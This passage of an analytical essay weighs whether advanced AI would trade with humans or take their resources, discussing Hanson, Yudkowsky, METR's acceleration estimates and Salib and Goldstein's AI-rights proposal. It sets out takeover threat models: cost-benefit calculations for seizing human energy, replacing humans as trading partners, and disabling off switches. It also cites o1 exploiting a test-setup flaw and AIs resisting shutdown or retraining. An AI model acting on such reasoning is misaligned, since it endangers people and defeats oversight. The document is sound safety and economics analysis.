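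Ricardo's reasoning still applies in part. A country with good ore or cheap electricity has a lower opportunity cost for some goods, even if it has little experience making them, and an AI without its own mines would have reason to buy from it. But these differences can shrink as the AI acquires resources or improves at its weakest tasks. Gains from specialisation would remain even if every difference in natural ability disappeared, so Hanson's argument is harder to dismiss than an appeal to comparative advantage. However, his argument doesn't show that an AI would buy from humans, since the specialists could all be AIs.

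### AI as a collection of services

Drexler's later work is closer than his earlier nanofactory proposal to Hanson's view. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler 2019) describes advanced AI as a growing collection of services, each of which does a particular kind of task, such as translating text or designing a product. Some of the services develop new services. Since AI research is made up of tasks, AI can speed it up, but the improvement happens across many systems instead of inside one agent that rewrites itself. Together, the services could eventually do anything a superintelligent agent could. Drexler therefore sees little value in building such an agent, and thinks that if one did appear, the world would probably already have services of similar ability.

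This matters for the choice between making and buying because an AI's lead over its suppliers would be small. An AI that wanted a better chip design could order one from a service that was already superhuman at designing chips. To do better alone, it would have to beat services that improved along with the rest of the economy. Its best suppliers would mostly be other AI systems.

But Drexler describes how AI systems divide their work and says little about who owns them. If one company owned them all, the work they did for each other would be in-house production. Drexler also stresses the advantages of pooling experience. When one self-driving car meets an unusual situation, every car in the fleet can learn from it, which spreads the cost of learning across the fleet. This gives someone who needs only a few cars a reason to buy the software from the owner of a large fleet. It also favours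 a few very large suppliers, which could eventually supply most of each other's needs.

The general models that now lead the field look less specialised than Drexler's services. Some readers of *Your Left Brain* defend his side by arguing that even a general model needs information about the particular job, such as a company's documents or a client's preferences, and becomes a specialist once it has this information. That is true in a weak sense, but the specialisation lasts only as long as the job. A model that can give tax advice in the morning and design chips in the afternoon has much less need to buy either service than a person does.

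### Learning from customers

Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, argues that the way companies train AI gives it a reason to stay connected to the economy. AI systems get good at what they can practise, and a data centre largely cut off from the economy has no way to practise most kinds of work. Many people expect that such a data centre could quickly produce a system that is superhuman at everything once AI can do all AI research, but Reed thinks it would lack the data.

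Programming is an exception because the code programmers leave behind is the work itself. For most other jobs, the internet has descriptions and advice but no record of the job being done. Reed compares learning from this material to learning chess from commentary instead of from games. He also cites Mechanize, a company that builds practice environments for AI, which describes an engineer spending a week on one environment to correct one failure. If this is typical, automating AI research would not by itself give AI every other skill.

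One reply is that future AI could learn from much less data. Reed answers that this doesn't help when there is no data at all. Another reply is that the AI could simulate the missing experience, but then it would need some way to check the simulation. Even in programming, he notes, the people who maintain software projects would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on SWE-bench, a widely used test. An AI that improved itself against such tests would improve more at the tests than at the work. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one when people make it their target. Some information, such as exactly what customers will choose once they have options, can't be simulated because it doesn't exist yet.

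A third objection is that the isolated AI might develop a general method for learning on the job and then pick up everything else soon after leaving the data centre. Reed doubts that it could recognise a good method without a varied set of real problems to test it on. This answer is weaker than his earlier ones, because programming, mathematics and games already provide many varied problems, and a method that worked on all of them might well work elsewhere. Even then, the AI would need some time in the outside world, though perhaps only weeks, whereas Reed expects a long, slow process.

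Reed's argument also gives more direct support to the idea that an AI would sell than to the idea that it would buy. A company can get data by providing a service and watching what happens, or by paying organisations that already have records of real work. Reed expects such organisations to have more bargaining power than they realise. But he also suggests that an AI company's best strategy may be to take over whole industries one at a time and run them itself, in which case it would get its data from in-house production. The argument gives people a role, since what they want can only be learned from them, but it doesn't guarantee anyone a wage, because they could fill that role as paying customers.

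### Limits of human minds and limits of machines

*Your Left Brain* argues that economists have mistaken specialisation, a way round human limits, for a general truth about intelligence. People specialise because nobody can fit all knowledge into one head, teaching is slow, and a person can't practise law and medicine at the same time. An AI that had learned contract law could pass the skill to another by copying its weights, the numbers in which a model stores what it has learned. The two halves of a brain don't trade, and the essay asks why AIs would stay separate enough to need trade. Yudkowsky likewise remarked in the debate that people tackle big problems in large groups only because there is no such thing as one big human.

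The example of the two identical AIs shows how much of Hanson's case this removes. If each AI spends its 20 hours of preparation learning, one can learn to design, the other can learn to make parts, and each can then copy the other's skill. Each has 80 hours left, enough to make 40 designs and 40 parts for itself, so they get the whole benefit of specialising without exchanging any goods. But if each spends the 20 hours building a machine, copying the other's knowledge doesn't help, because each would still have to build the second machine itself, so trade still raises output by a third.

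Copying skills may be harder than this. Readers of the essay point out that a model can take in only so much text at once, so it can't read everything another has learned. If models instead learn by changing their weights as they work, copies of the same model will gradually diverge, and a skill that one has learned may not work in another. An AI that accepts weights from a stranger may also be accepting a hidden flaw or a deliberate trick. Buying finished parts is safer, because the buyer can inspect them without letting the seller change how it thinks. These difficulties matter most between AIs with different owners or goals. Copies that share their goals and started from the same weights would find sharing easier, and they would count as one AI anyway.

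Hanson's argument from small insights also depends partly on human limits. If finding those insights takes a large community because one team has too few people, an AI with millions of copies could supply the whole community. It would have more trouble replacing the users. The same machine will have different problems in a humid climate than in a cold one, and the AI won't learn about them until the machine is in those places, however many copies it runs.

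Physical production has advantages of scale that don't depend on how minds work. Hanson mentions a rough rule that, for plants that process bulk materials, output grows with a plant's volume while the cost of building and running its machinery grows with its surface area. A plant with eight times the output therefore costs about four times as much, which halves the cost per unit. By the same rule, a plant with a thousandth of the output costs a hundredth as much, so each unit costs ten times as much. An AI that needed only that small an output would pay heavily to make its own, however intelligent it was.

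Large plants aren't always better. Hanson notes that small local ones can deliver faster, offer more variety and save on transport. In the 1970s, many people expected everyone to share a few huge computers because computing was cheaper on big machines, but personal computers spread because shared machines were so much trouble to administer. He concludes that nobody can predict from one or two such factors how local production will become. An AI could also build and own the large plants. Once it wants the whole output of a full-sized plant, it can make the good itself without a higher unit cost. Scale then gives it a reason to buy only if its suppliers have also grown.

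## The case that a fast takeoff would bring production in-house

Large outside suppliers are useful to an AI only while they keep up with it. In his 2008 exchange with Hanson, Yudkowsky argued that they might not keep up. He described an AI that leaves the rest of the economy behind through recursive self-improvement, improving its own thinking and then using the better thinking to improve itself again. An AI that grew this way would have reasons that ordinary firms lack to stop buying from suppliers.

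### Improvement that feeds on itself

Yudkowsky attributes Engelbart's failure to how little his tools could improve the minds that used them. Suppose Engelbart overestimated tenfold how much of the work of writing is struggling with the typewriter. He would expect cutting and pasting to make people 20 per cent more productive, when the real gain would be 2 per cent. Most of the work is thinking of something good to write, which the software couldn't improve. Yudkowsky compares this to an optimising compiler, a program that makes other programs run faster. A compiler applied to its own code might speed itself up by half, but only once, because running faster doesn't help it find more improvements. An AI that improved its own methods of thinking would also get better at finding further improvements.

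*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky 2013) compares AI self-improvement to a nuclear chain reaction. A neutron in a reactor can split an atom and release more neutrons, and k is the average number that result. The reaction dies away if k is below 1 and grows if k is above 1. For an AI, k stands for how much further improvement each improvement makes possible. Nobody knows how to calculate it, so Yudkowsky sketches what different values would mean. If k is below 1, progress fizzles out because each advance is so much harder than the last. If k is slightly above 1, AI gradually speeds up the whole economy and no single system contributes more than a small share of the progress, a view he attributes roughly to Hanson. If k is well above 1, the first system that can keep improving itself pulls away from everyone else.

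Yudkowsky thinks k could be well above 1, partly because human brains don't seem to have become drastically harder to improve as they evolved. The step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* didn't take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. He adds that people invented farming, science and computers without being able to enlarge their brains or speed them up, as an AI could. These are reasons to take a high k seriously, but they don't give a value for it. Yudkowsky calls his sketch of evolution incredibly oversimplified, and natural selection may be a poor guide to how hard the same gains would be for engineers.

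The speed of a chain reaction also depends on when the neutrons arrive. In the first reactor, which Enrico Fermi started up in Chicago in 1942, k was 1.0006 and the neutron count doubled every two minutes. About 0.6 per cent of the neutrons came late, from the slower breakdown of other atoms, and without them k would have been below 1. If k had reached 1.0006 without the late neutrons, the count would have doubled every tenth of a second.

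Bought inputs slow an AI's self-improvement the way delayed neutrons slow a nuclear chain reaction. An AI that needs new chips for every round of improvement can't improve faster than the chips arrive. Yudkowsky uses "prompt critical", the term for a chain reaction that sustains itself without delayed neutrons, for an AI that can reinvest its gains quickly, without waiting for anyone to build a chip factory.

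Even the AI in Yudkowsky's scenario buys some things at first. It rewrites its own software and buys or steals time on many more computers. When those gains run out, it emails DNA sequences to laboratories that make proteins to order, some within 72 hours. It uses the proteins to build molecular factories, and then makes its own processors. Its few purchases arrive quickly, and it uses them to become able to make everything else it needs. Yudkowsky expects a rational AI to get its resources wherever they are cheapest, so he and Hanson disagree about how long other people would remain the cheapest source.

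### Why a faster AI would stop buying

A company that buys an input can't improve how its supplier makes it. In his debate post *Total Nano Domination*, Yudkowsky points out that someone in Engelbart's position would still have to get chips from Intel and power from an electric company, however good his software became. If a team produces only 1 per cent of the progress it uses, making the team 50 per cent better adds only half a per cent to its overall pace. If an AI takes over more of its supply chain, it can apply its improvements to more of what it uses.

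The last outside supplier can hold up the whole process. Yudkowsky remarks that automating one operation does little while people still run the others, because the process as a whole can't go at full speed. Suppose a product takes ten steps of a month each. If the AI does nine of them a thousand times faster and an outside supplier still does the tenth, the product takes just over a month instead of ten. If the AI does the tenth step that fast too, it takes about seven hours. The faster the AI becomes relative to its remaining supplier, the more it gains by replacing it.

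An ordinary company that wants to replace a supplier has to find people who know the trade. An AI could assign copies of itself, which could soon learn what they don't know if they think quickly. Yudkowsky imagines computer emulations of human brains that run 10,000 times as fast as people. They would do more than a year's thinking in an hour, and a 72-hour delivery would feel like a wait of 82 years. He didn't expect this future, but used it to show how fast a small lead could grow.

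The AI could speed up its suppliers by giving them its better methods, and go on buying from them. But it would lose some of its lead, because the suppliers could also use those methods for themselves or for other customers. Yudkowsky doubts that rivals in a fast race would share, because each would have to trust that none of the others was holding back a trick that made its own minds ten times faster. An AI without that trust would have a reason to make a part itself, even at a higher cost.

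### What a delay costs

Suppose an AI orders a part that takes six months to arrive. If the AI's capacity doubles every two years, it will be about 1.2 times as large when the part comes, and the part will be nearly as useful as when it was ordered. If capacity doubles every month, the AI will be 64 times as large, so the part will add only a sixty-fourth as much relative to its capacity. To get the same proportional benefit, the AI would have to order 64 parts, and the supplier might need to expand enormously within six months to make them.

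The AI could instead make a worse machine sooner. Suppose a bought machine takes six months to arrive and a home-made one takes a month to build, and that they cost the same when ordered and last equally long. The home-made machine starts work five months earlier. If the AI can reinvest the machine's output and double it every month, each unit produced now is worth 32 units produced five months later. The AI therefore does better with the home-made machine if that machine is more than 1/32 as productive as the bought one.

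| Time for the AI's capacity to double | Growth during a six-month wait | Least productive home-made machine worth having, relative to the bought one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 64-fold | 3% |
| 3 months | 4-fold | 31% |
| 6 months | 2-fold | 56% |
| 1 year | 1.4-fold | 75% |
| 2 years | 1.2-fold | 87% |

If the doubling time is two years, the AI should make its own machine only if it is almost as good at making machines as the supplier. If the doubling time is one month, the AI can be much worse than the supplier and still be better off making its own.

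This example works only if the AI can keep growing while it waits. If it can't grow without the part, the delivery time limits its growth, and its capacity never doubles every month. The example therefore applies to inputs that the AI can do without for a while or replace with something worse. If there is no substitute, it has to wait, however much it loses by waiting.

The delivery delay matters as much as the doubling time. Goods in a warehouse and rented computers are available almost at once, so a fast-growing AI would stop ordering custom machinery long before it stopped renting computers.

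A doubling every month is an extreme assumption. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* explores a version of it for Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview, supposing that the length of task such models can manage doubles monthly. It warns against putting much confidence in an extrapolation from so little data. The ability to do longer tasks also doesn't necessarily mean more capacity, since a model that can do a week's work may need far more computing to do it.

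### What the argument assumes

The argument requires that the AI grow quickly compared with the time its suppliers take to deliver, and that those suppliers fall behind it. To stop buying physical goods, it must also be able to make them. Its range of skills determines how many suppliers it could replace. Secrecy helps the AI stay ahead, but the argument doesn't depend on secrecy.

Hanson found the speed hardest to believe. In his post *Stuck In Throat*, he objected that a doubling time like an hour was far out of line with past growth and with what most AI researchers he had talked to expected. He especially doubted that an AI could grow so fast that rival teams had no time to react. But the argument for in-house production also applies at slower speeds. At a doubling time of three months, a home-made machine is worth having even if it is only a third as productive as a bought one. Hanson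 himself thought the economy might come to double within months.

But Hanson expected suppliers to speed up too. A chipmaker in an economy that doubled every month would have to deliver much faster or lose its customers. The argument therefore requires the AI to be ahead of its suppliers, as well as fast.

In a comment on Hanson's post *Total Tech Wars*, Yudkowsky described three patterns of progress. Progress might be smooth enough that nobody pulls far ahead, even if projects share nothing. It might be steep enough that one project wins unless the projects share their advances. Or it might come in sudden jumps, after which one project could dominate even if everyone had been sharing. He thought nanotechnology probably fit the second pattern and AI the third. Hanson replied that this would make AI far more winner-take-all than any earlier technology, and that he had yet to see a good enough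 argument for it.

Hanson accepted that one group could gain enormous wealth if computers were already cheap when it made the last breakthrough needed to emulate a human brain, because it could suddenly run workers for far less than a human wage. A lead is therefore more likely when hardware becomes cheap before the right software exists. Yudkowsky thought AI was in this position, because people didn't yet know how to make full use of the hardware they had.

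The size of the AI's lead also affects whom it stops buying from. Yudkowsky considers the possibility that many AI projects trade improvements and take off together. They couldn't easily apply those improvements to human brains, so people would still fall behind. An AI might then keep buying from other AIs after it had stopped buying from humans. It would stop buying from everyone only if it got ahead of the other AIs too.

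An AI with narrow skills might bring its chip design in-house and still buy everything else. Hanson asked whether a single measure of "smarts" could describe what different AIs can do. He sympathised with Douglas Lenat, an AI researcher who had concluded that AIs learned slowly mainly because they knew so little. Lenat's project, Cyc, was entering common-sense knowledge into a computer by hand. If Lenat was right, an AI would need to learn a great deal for each new trade, however good its basic design. Yudkowsky replied that Cyc contained almost no real knowledge. He argued that if someone replaced its English words with random labels, Cyc would have little left that it could use.

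Developers have since built much more general systems than Cyc by training them on text instead of entering facts by hand. This supports Yudkowsky's view that one system can work in many trades. It doesn't refute Hanson's point that each trade requires a lot of knowledge, and some of that knowledge may exist only inside the firms an AI would try to replace.

Secrecy matters most if progress is steep but without sudden jumps, because the leader then pulls ahead only if it doesn't share. With sudden jumps, it could pull ahead even if it shared, and if progress is smooth, keeping secrets won't be enough. In *Total Tech Wars*, Hanson warned that an all-out race can start just because each side expects the others to treat the situation as one. He wanted companies to seek profits and let themselves depend on each other, each expecting the others to do the same. This is good advice, but companies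 may not follow it.

Making physical goods is a separate problem from improving software. Hanson replied to Yudkowsky that full automation need not mean local production, because each group might automate a different part of the process and ship its products to the others. Yudkowsky answered that a typical computer did its hard calculations on its own general-purpose chips, even though special-purpose hardware does many tasks faster and sending data costs almost nothing. Hanson thought both computing and manufacturing were well adapted to the conditions of the time, and that nobody knew whether future conditions would favour doing more locally or less. Computing has since moved towards the specialisation Hanson described, and much of the heaviest work, including AI, now runs on specialised chips in distant data centres.

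Yudkowsky also accepted that a machine can be partly self-replicating, making 90 or even 99 per cent of itself but still needing one expensive chip from somewhere else. An AI with such machines would make nearly everything it used, but its growth would still depend on the seller of the chip. Another reason he was willing to believe in a gradual path to nanotechnology was that design and debugging would take immense work even after manufacturing became easy. A fast-improving AI could probably speed up the design, but it would still have to test the results.

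### How fast AI research is moving

The best outside evidence on whether AI is already speeding up its own development is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, which evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about fifteen staff. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks.

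Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on an index of benchmarks rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the speed-up, and saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

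Doubling the pace of AI progress takes much more than doubling the pace of research work, as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Models improve through better algorithms and more training compute. If compute grows as before, algorithms have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and compute for experiments. If these matter equally, the pace of discovery rises only with the square root of labour, so researchers must do four to nine times as much work. They also use up the easy discoveries sooner. Cotra therefore estimates that AI now makes Anthropic's researchers about ten times as productive, which is close to the twelvefold gain that staff report informally.

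Compute accounts for much of the gap between a tenfold gain in labour and a twofold gain in progress, and it depends on chips from outside suppliers. This partly supports Hanson, who would expect a company that became ten times better at one thing to be held back by everything it still had to buy. It also partly supports the case for in-house production, because the more the chip supply holds the company back, the more it would gain by finding a faster way to get chips, as in the example of the ten-step product.

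These figures also roughly place today's AI in the table above. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute grows tenfold a year, which means it doubles every 3.6 months. At that rate, a home-made machine is worth having if it is at least 38 per cent as productive as the bought one. If one company's progress were twice as fast, its effective compute would grow a hundredfold a year and double every 1.8 months, and the threshold would fall to 15 per cent. This treats effective compute as the AI's whole productive capacity, which overstates how fast the rest of that capacity could grow.

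It also leaves out where the growth comes from. In Genewein and colleagues' breakdown, better hardware contributes a factor of about 1.5 a year, more spending on hardware 2.5, and better algorithms 3. Measured in doublings, more than half of the growth therefore comes from better and more plentiful chips. An AI that stopped buying chips before it could make them would lose that growth.

Cotra argues that if the acceleration compounds, a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Genewein and colleagues agree that AI research could compound in this way, but point out that growth in finite systems usually reaches a limit and flattens into an S-shape. They say the point at which AI research would level off is unknown.

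OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures what coding agents do for the company's own researchers, and its results are more uneven. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that in October, agents working without human help completed 46 per cent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13 to 35 per cent. Part of the increase may come from researchers changing which tasks they handed over. Success also varied by type of task, from 79 per cent for watching training runs for problems to 25 per cent for writing the code that runs finished models for users.

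An AI that fails at three quarters of one kind of programming can't yet take over its own developer's work, let alone every supplier's. People also still direct the research. In September, Fortune (2026) reported OpenAI as saying that people chose its research priorities and judged which results to pursue. This may not last. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that staff credited people with the ideas they discussed from the model GPT-6 Astra's development, but said that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped produce key insights for GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had no confidence of continuing to have better ideas than the AI.

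OpenAI also asked its staff what they would give up to keep their agents. The median answer was 30 per cent of their team's compute or 40 per cent of its people. The question was hypothetical, but the answers suggest that staff would find it harder to lose a given share of their compute than the same share of their colleagues.

### How far ahead the leader is

Faster progress can widen the gap between developers even if a rival stays the same number of months behind. A six-month lead means about three times the effective compute if effective compute grows tenfold a year, ten times if it grows a hundredfold a year, and 64 times if it doubles every month. This is why Yudkowsky expected races to become less stable as AI sped up. A lead that seems harmless now could later put a developer well ahead of its suppliers and rivals.

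There is little direct evidence on the size of present leads. When METR included models from all developers, its estimate of the acceleration fell from 1.9 to 1.4. Anthropic may be pulling ahead, but Bot Mutiny reports two other explanations from METR: Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' are.

Other signs suggest that the leading AI companies are close in ability. Genewein and colleagues cite 2026 work by both OpenAI and Anthropic on refuting the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how hard certain logic problems are. If either company had been far ahead in mathematics, the other would probably not have reached the same result in the same year.

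Older abilities also spread quickly. Genewein and colleagues cite estimates that the price of reaching a fixed benchmark score has fallen between 5-fold and 13-fold a year since 2023. For models that anyone can download and run, they put the gain from better algorithms alone at about threefold a year. They expect today's cognitive work to become a commodity sold by many interchangeable suppliers. An AI would then have little reason to do routine cognitive work itself rather than buy it from other AIs, unless it needed the very best model or couldn't trust anyone else's.

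Public comparisons may miss part of the lead, however, because companies use their best models internally before releasing them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says that public models alone are consistent with a steady pace broken by one jump. The acceleration is clear only when unreleased models are included. The companies also guard their methods. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, describing it as confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Yudkowsky's assumption of secrecy therefore looks realistic, though Anthropic's rivals still seem close enough to make a decisive lead uncertain.

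All this evidence is about software, and mostly about tasks with clear answers. OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents write code and run experiments using chips from other companies. Faster research makes those chips more valuable, because each one can do more useful work. The first effect of a fast takeoff in software would therefore probably be larger orders to outside suppliers. To replace those suppliers, an AI would also have to build and run factories much faster than people do, and writing code quickly is only weak evidence that it could.

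## The case that an AI would take resources instead of trading

An AI that needs factories, land and electricity quickly could take what already exists. Comparative advantage doesn't rule this out. It shows that both parties do better by trading than by leaving each other alone, but a party strong enough to rob the other has that as a third option.

*Why comparative advantage does not help horses*, an online post, describes a version of Ricardo's example in which the dictator of England conquers Portugal. The dictator would still want to assign work by comparative advantage, because that maximizes the two countries' combined output. But the Portuguese could no longer refuse a bad bargain and keep to themselves, so the dictator would decide how to divide the proceeds and whether the Portuguese gained.

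Ricardo's result therefore requires that each side can own itself and walk away. Horses could do neither, so the post treats their fate as outside the theory rather than a failure of it. That is a fair defence of Ricardo, but it's little comfort to people facing an AI they can't refuse. A conqueror may take both land and labour, and if it can't make the conquered work, it may have no reason to keep them alive.

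### One part in two billion of the Sun's light

Yudkowsky's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* disputes the popular reassurance that the Solar System is too large for a superintelligence to bother with our planet. He imagines an AI that surrounds the Sun with collectors to capture all its light. If it left a gap for Earth, it would lose about one part in 2.2 billion of that energy. The same fraction of the businessman Bernard Arnault's $170 billion is $77. Arnault could easily give a stranger $77, but he has no reason to, and Yudkowsky expects an AI with no regard for people to treat their sunlight the same way.

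People could pay an AI for sunlight only if what they made with the light was worth more to the AI than what the AI could make with it. Yudkowsky thinks that would be odd. Ricardo's arithmetic of comparative advantage doesn't settle the question, because it assumes that people continue to exist.

Sparing Earth would take so little of an AI's resources that an AI with even a slight regard for people would probably do it. Yudkowsky accepts this, but doubts that anyone knows how to make an AI care even that much. By his figures, a human body runs on about 100 watts, so 800 gigawatts, about five millionths of the sunlight that reaches Earth, would sustain everyone alive.

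He also argues that an AI would want all the Sun's light because companies train AI on ever harder problems, which rewards persistence, and would replace a system that was content with little. He cites a security test of OpenAI's model o1, which had to break into a server that had failed to start. The model found a flaw in the test setup, started the server itself and made it print the answer. This is evidence of persistence at a task that people had set, but only weak evidence that an AI would want unlimited energy for itself. Commercial pressure is a better argument, though it directly favours AI that works hard for customers.

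### What the AI could do with a human's energy

In *Comparative and absolute advantage in AI*, Armstrong imagines an AI that can make a cat video with 20 joules or buy one from a human for two hamburgers, which take it 10 joules to make. The human uses 10,000 joules per video. If the human makes 100 videos a day and sells them all, trade saves the AI 1,000 joules a day, enough to make 50 more videos. Seizing the human's energy would give the AI 1,000,000 joules a day, enough to make 50,000. If the AI would lose only the trade by failing, it should try whenever its chance of success is above one in a thousand. Armstrong says it would try at one in 50,000, which doesn't follow from his figures, but even one in a thousand is alarmingly low.

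If the AI becomes ten times as efficient at both tasks, buying 100 videos saves it only 100 joules. That is still enough to make 50 videos, so its gain from trade hasn't changed. But the AI could now make 500,000 videos with the human's energy, so it should try to seize that energy if its chance of success is above one in 10,000.

Strong countries don't usually treat weak ones like this. Armstrong points out that a country rarely has an absolute advantage in everything, let alone such a large one. Most of a country's value is also in its people, whom an invader would have to win over, and its infrastructure, which the invader would have to rebuild. Leaders also have to persuade their own public, and they seldom plan for the very long run. An AI might face none of these restraints.

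### Replacing a trading partner with a better one

An AI that values trade might still want to get rid of the people it trades with. Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015), in *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, object that the argument from gains from trade assumes the AI lacks the will or the opportunity to eliminate people and replace them with a better trading partner. In Armstrong's example, a human makes 100 videos a day for sale, but the energy that supports that human could run a second AI that makes 50,000. The first AI would then buy more than before, but not from people.

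People do something similar when they clear a forest for houses because the species living there have little economic value. Sotala and Yampolskiy also cite the historian Gregory Clark's figures for Britain's working horses, whose numbers fell from 3.25 million in 1901 to fewer than two million in 1924. The decline required no hostility toward the horses, because their owners switched to engines and stopped breeding replacements once the horses' work no longer paid for their feed.

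### When trade beats seizure

An AI that cares only about its own gain does better to trade than to seize if

T + C > R

T is the value to the AI of the future trade it would lose by attacking. C is the expected cost of the conflict, including weapons, damage to the resources, and the risk of losing. R is what the resources would be worth to the AI if it got them intact and for free.

In Armstrong's example, T is a thousandth of R, so to deter the AI, its losses from conflict have to make up the other 99.9 per cent. In Yudkowsky's, R is so small compared with the AI's income that a one-in-two-billion chance of losing everything would cancel the gain. The size of the Solar System makes the AI easier to deter from taking Earth's sunlight, though it gives the AI no reason to be generous. But the AI is easier to deter only once it has the rest of the Sun's energy. At the start, almost every factory,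 mine and power station it could use is on Earth, and people own them.

### What a conflict would cost

The legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein give the fullest argument that peaceful trade could be better than seizure. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) begins with a hypothetical war between humans and AIs that destroys 20 per cent of all resources and that each side is equally likely to win. Each side can expect 40 per cent from fighting, so both prefer any peaceful division that gives each more than that.

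The terms get worse for people as the AI gets stronger. If it has a 95 per cent chance of winning the same war, it expects 76 per cent of the resources from fighting, and a settlement could leave people with between 4 and 24 per cent. If the war would destroy only 1 per cent of resources, that range narrows to between 5 and 6 per cent. Both sides still prefer peace, but people can expect hardly more from it than from fighting.

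Salib and Goldstein argue that an AI would have to be very powerful to ignore the resources a war would use up or destroy. It would need weapons that took few resources to make, killed people without damaging anything useful, and acted before anyone could respond. People could also deliberately make war more harmful to an AI. One proposal is an emergency system that would cripple production of advanced AI chips if an AI attacked. Losing those chips would hurt an AI far more than people, who do most of their computing on ordinary hardware. An off switch that worked only some of the time would also make attacking riskier for an AI. But an AI able to win a war might also be able to disable these systems first, and people would have to convince it that they would use them.

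In AXRP's *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety* (2025), a podcast interview, Salib argues that the United States could seize Guatemala's natural resources without serious military difficulty, but even an easy conquest costs something, and Guatemalans are happy to sell their coffee. The comparison is encouraging about C, but Guatemala's resources are worth only modestly more in American hands, while the human's energy in Armstrong's example is worth hundreds of times more in the AI's hands.

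### Making trade worth more than war

Salib and Goldstein think that humans and AIs would start out in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, but both would be better off at peace than if both attacked. In their illustration, each side gets 3,000 units if neither attacks and 1,000 if both do. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing.

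They blame this partly on the law, which treats an AI as its developer's property. The developer can switch off or retrain an AI whose goals differ from the developer's, so the AI has little to lose by resisting. They think a legal right not to be switched off wouldn't solve the problem, because people couldn't convincingly promise to respect it as AIs grew stronger, and anything the AI gained from the right would be a loss to people.

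Salib and Goldstein propose giving AIs the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for harm. An AI could then design a vaccine in exchange for computing time, and a court could make either side keep the bargain. No court could enforce an agreement between humans and AIs not to destroy each other, because the court might not survive the breach. But if each small exchange brings each side 3 units of value, 1,667 exchanges bring each side 5,001, more than either could get from a successful attack.

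In this total, the last exchange is worth as much as the first. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that they leave out discounting, and say that including it would generally just require more exchanges. But if each exchange is worth 0.1 per cent less to the AI than the one before, an endless series is worth only 3,000 units, so no number of exchanges would be enough. The series exceeds 5,000 units only if the discount is below 0.06 per cent.

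An AI would have reason to discount future gains from trade if it could put seized resources to work. If 5,000 units could earn more than 3 units in the time one exchange takes, seizing them would be better than trading forever. Also, the human's energy in Armstrong's example arrives every day, so a longer future increases the gains from seizure and trade in the same proportion. Trade can win in the long run only if its yearly gain is larger than the yearly return on what the AI could take, net of the resources used to take it. An AI growing fast enough to bring its production in-house could earn a very high return.

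Even with contract rights and enough exchanges, a side that expects an attack does best to attack, so each side wants to cooperate only if it believes the other will. Salib and Goldstein therefore favour granting the rights early, while people could still dominate AIs. People would then be giving something up, which would make the grant a believable sign that they meant to cooperate. Barnett (2024), in *Consider granting AIs freedom*, makes the related argument that AIs with legal freedoms could pursue their goals openly and would have less reason to deceive people.

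The danger is that an AI could use its income to become strong enough to win a war. Salib and Goldstein would attach duties to the rights, such as a ban on AIs improving themselves without human oversight. They also argue that in the cases that matter, an AI without rights would attack anyway, so the rights could at worst delay the conflict and make it more destructive. That follows from their payoffs, but an AI with no rights and no wish to fight would be a counterexample. They don't show that such AIs are rare.

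Some evidence suggests that trade discourages violence between people. Salib and Goldstein cite research finding less religious conflict today in Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have long traded, and a randomised experiment in which Israelis who could trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. But in both cases the two sides had similar abilities, and neither could replace the other with something hundreds of times more productive.

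### Which resource the AI is short of

The value of trade also depends on what limits the AI. Salib and Goldstein imagine an AI that wants only to discover prime numbers. If it is short of chips, it gains by paying people to look after its servers, because people don't need AI chips to live and their work frees computing time for finding primes. If it is short of energy, each worker uses up some of the energy it needs. Salib and Goldstein accept that the AI would then do better to seize the power supply and let people starve.

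Yudkowsky's AI, which encloses the Sun because it always wants more energy, is of the second kind. The two sides agree about that AI but disagree about whether one like it is likely. Salib and Goldstein suggest that a powerful AI might relieve an energy shortage by building fusion reactors. This could work for a long time, but an AI with unlimited uses for energy would eventually run short again.

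A future shortage can cause conflict long before it arrives. In his AXRP interview, Salib accepts that if both sides can see that trade will stop being worthwhile on some near date, they should expect a conflict then, and each has a reason to strike first. If people expect AIs to keep getting stronger, they also have a reason to act while they can still win. To prevent this, trade has to look valuable indefinitely.

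### Other AIs as a reason to respect property

All of this treats AIs as one party. If there are many, each has to consider how the others would react to a seizure. Assadi, in *The case for AI property rights*, compares this to Alaska, where property is worth roughly $1 trillion, excluding the federal government's share. The other 49 states could change the constitution and take it all, and would easily win a war if Alaskans resisted. Assadi thinks they refrain mainly because people everywhere would then feel their own property was unsafe and stop investing, which would hurt the whole economy.

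AIs that seized human property would face the same problem, because each would have to wonder whether its own property would be seized next, especially as newer models overtook it. This risk raises C even if people can't fight back. The argument also works if nobody wants to buy human labour any more, whereas Salib and Goldstein's argument fails in that case once people have sold whatever else the AI wants.

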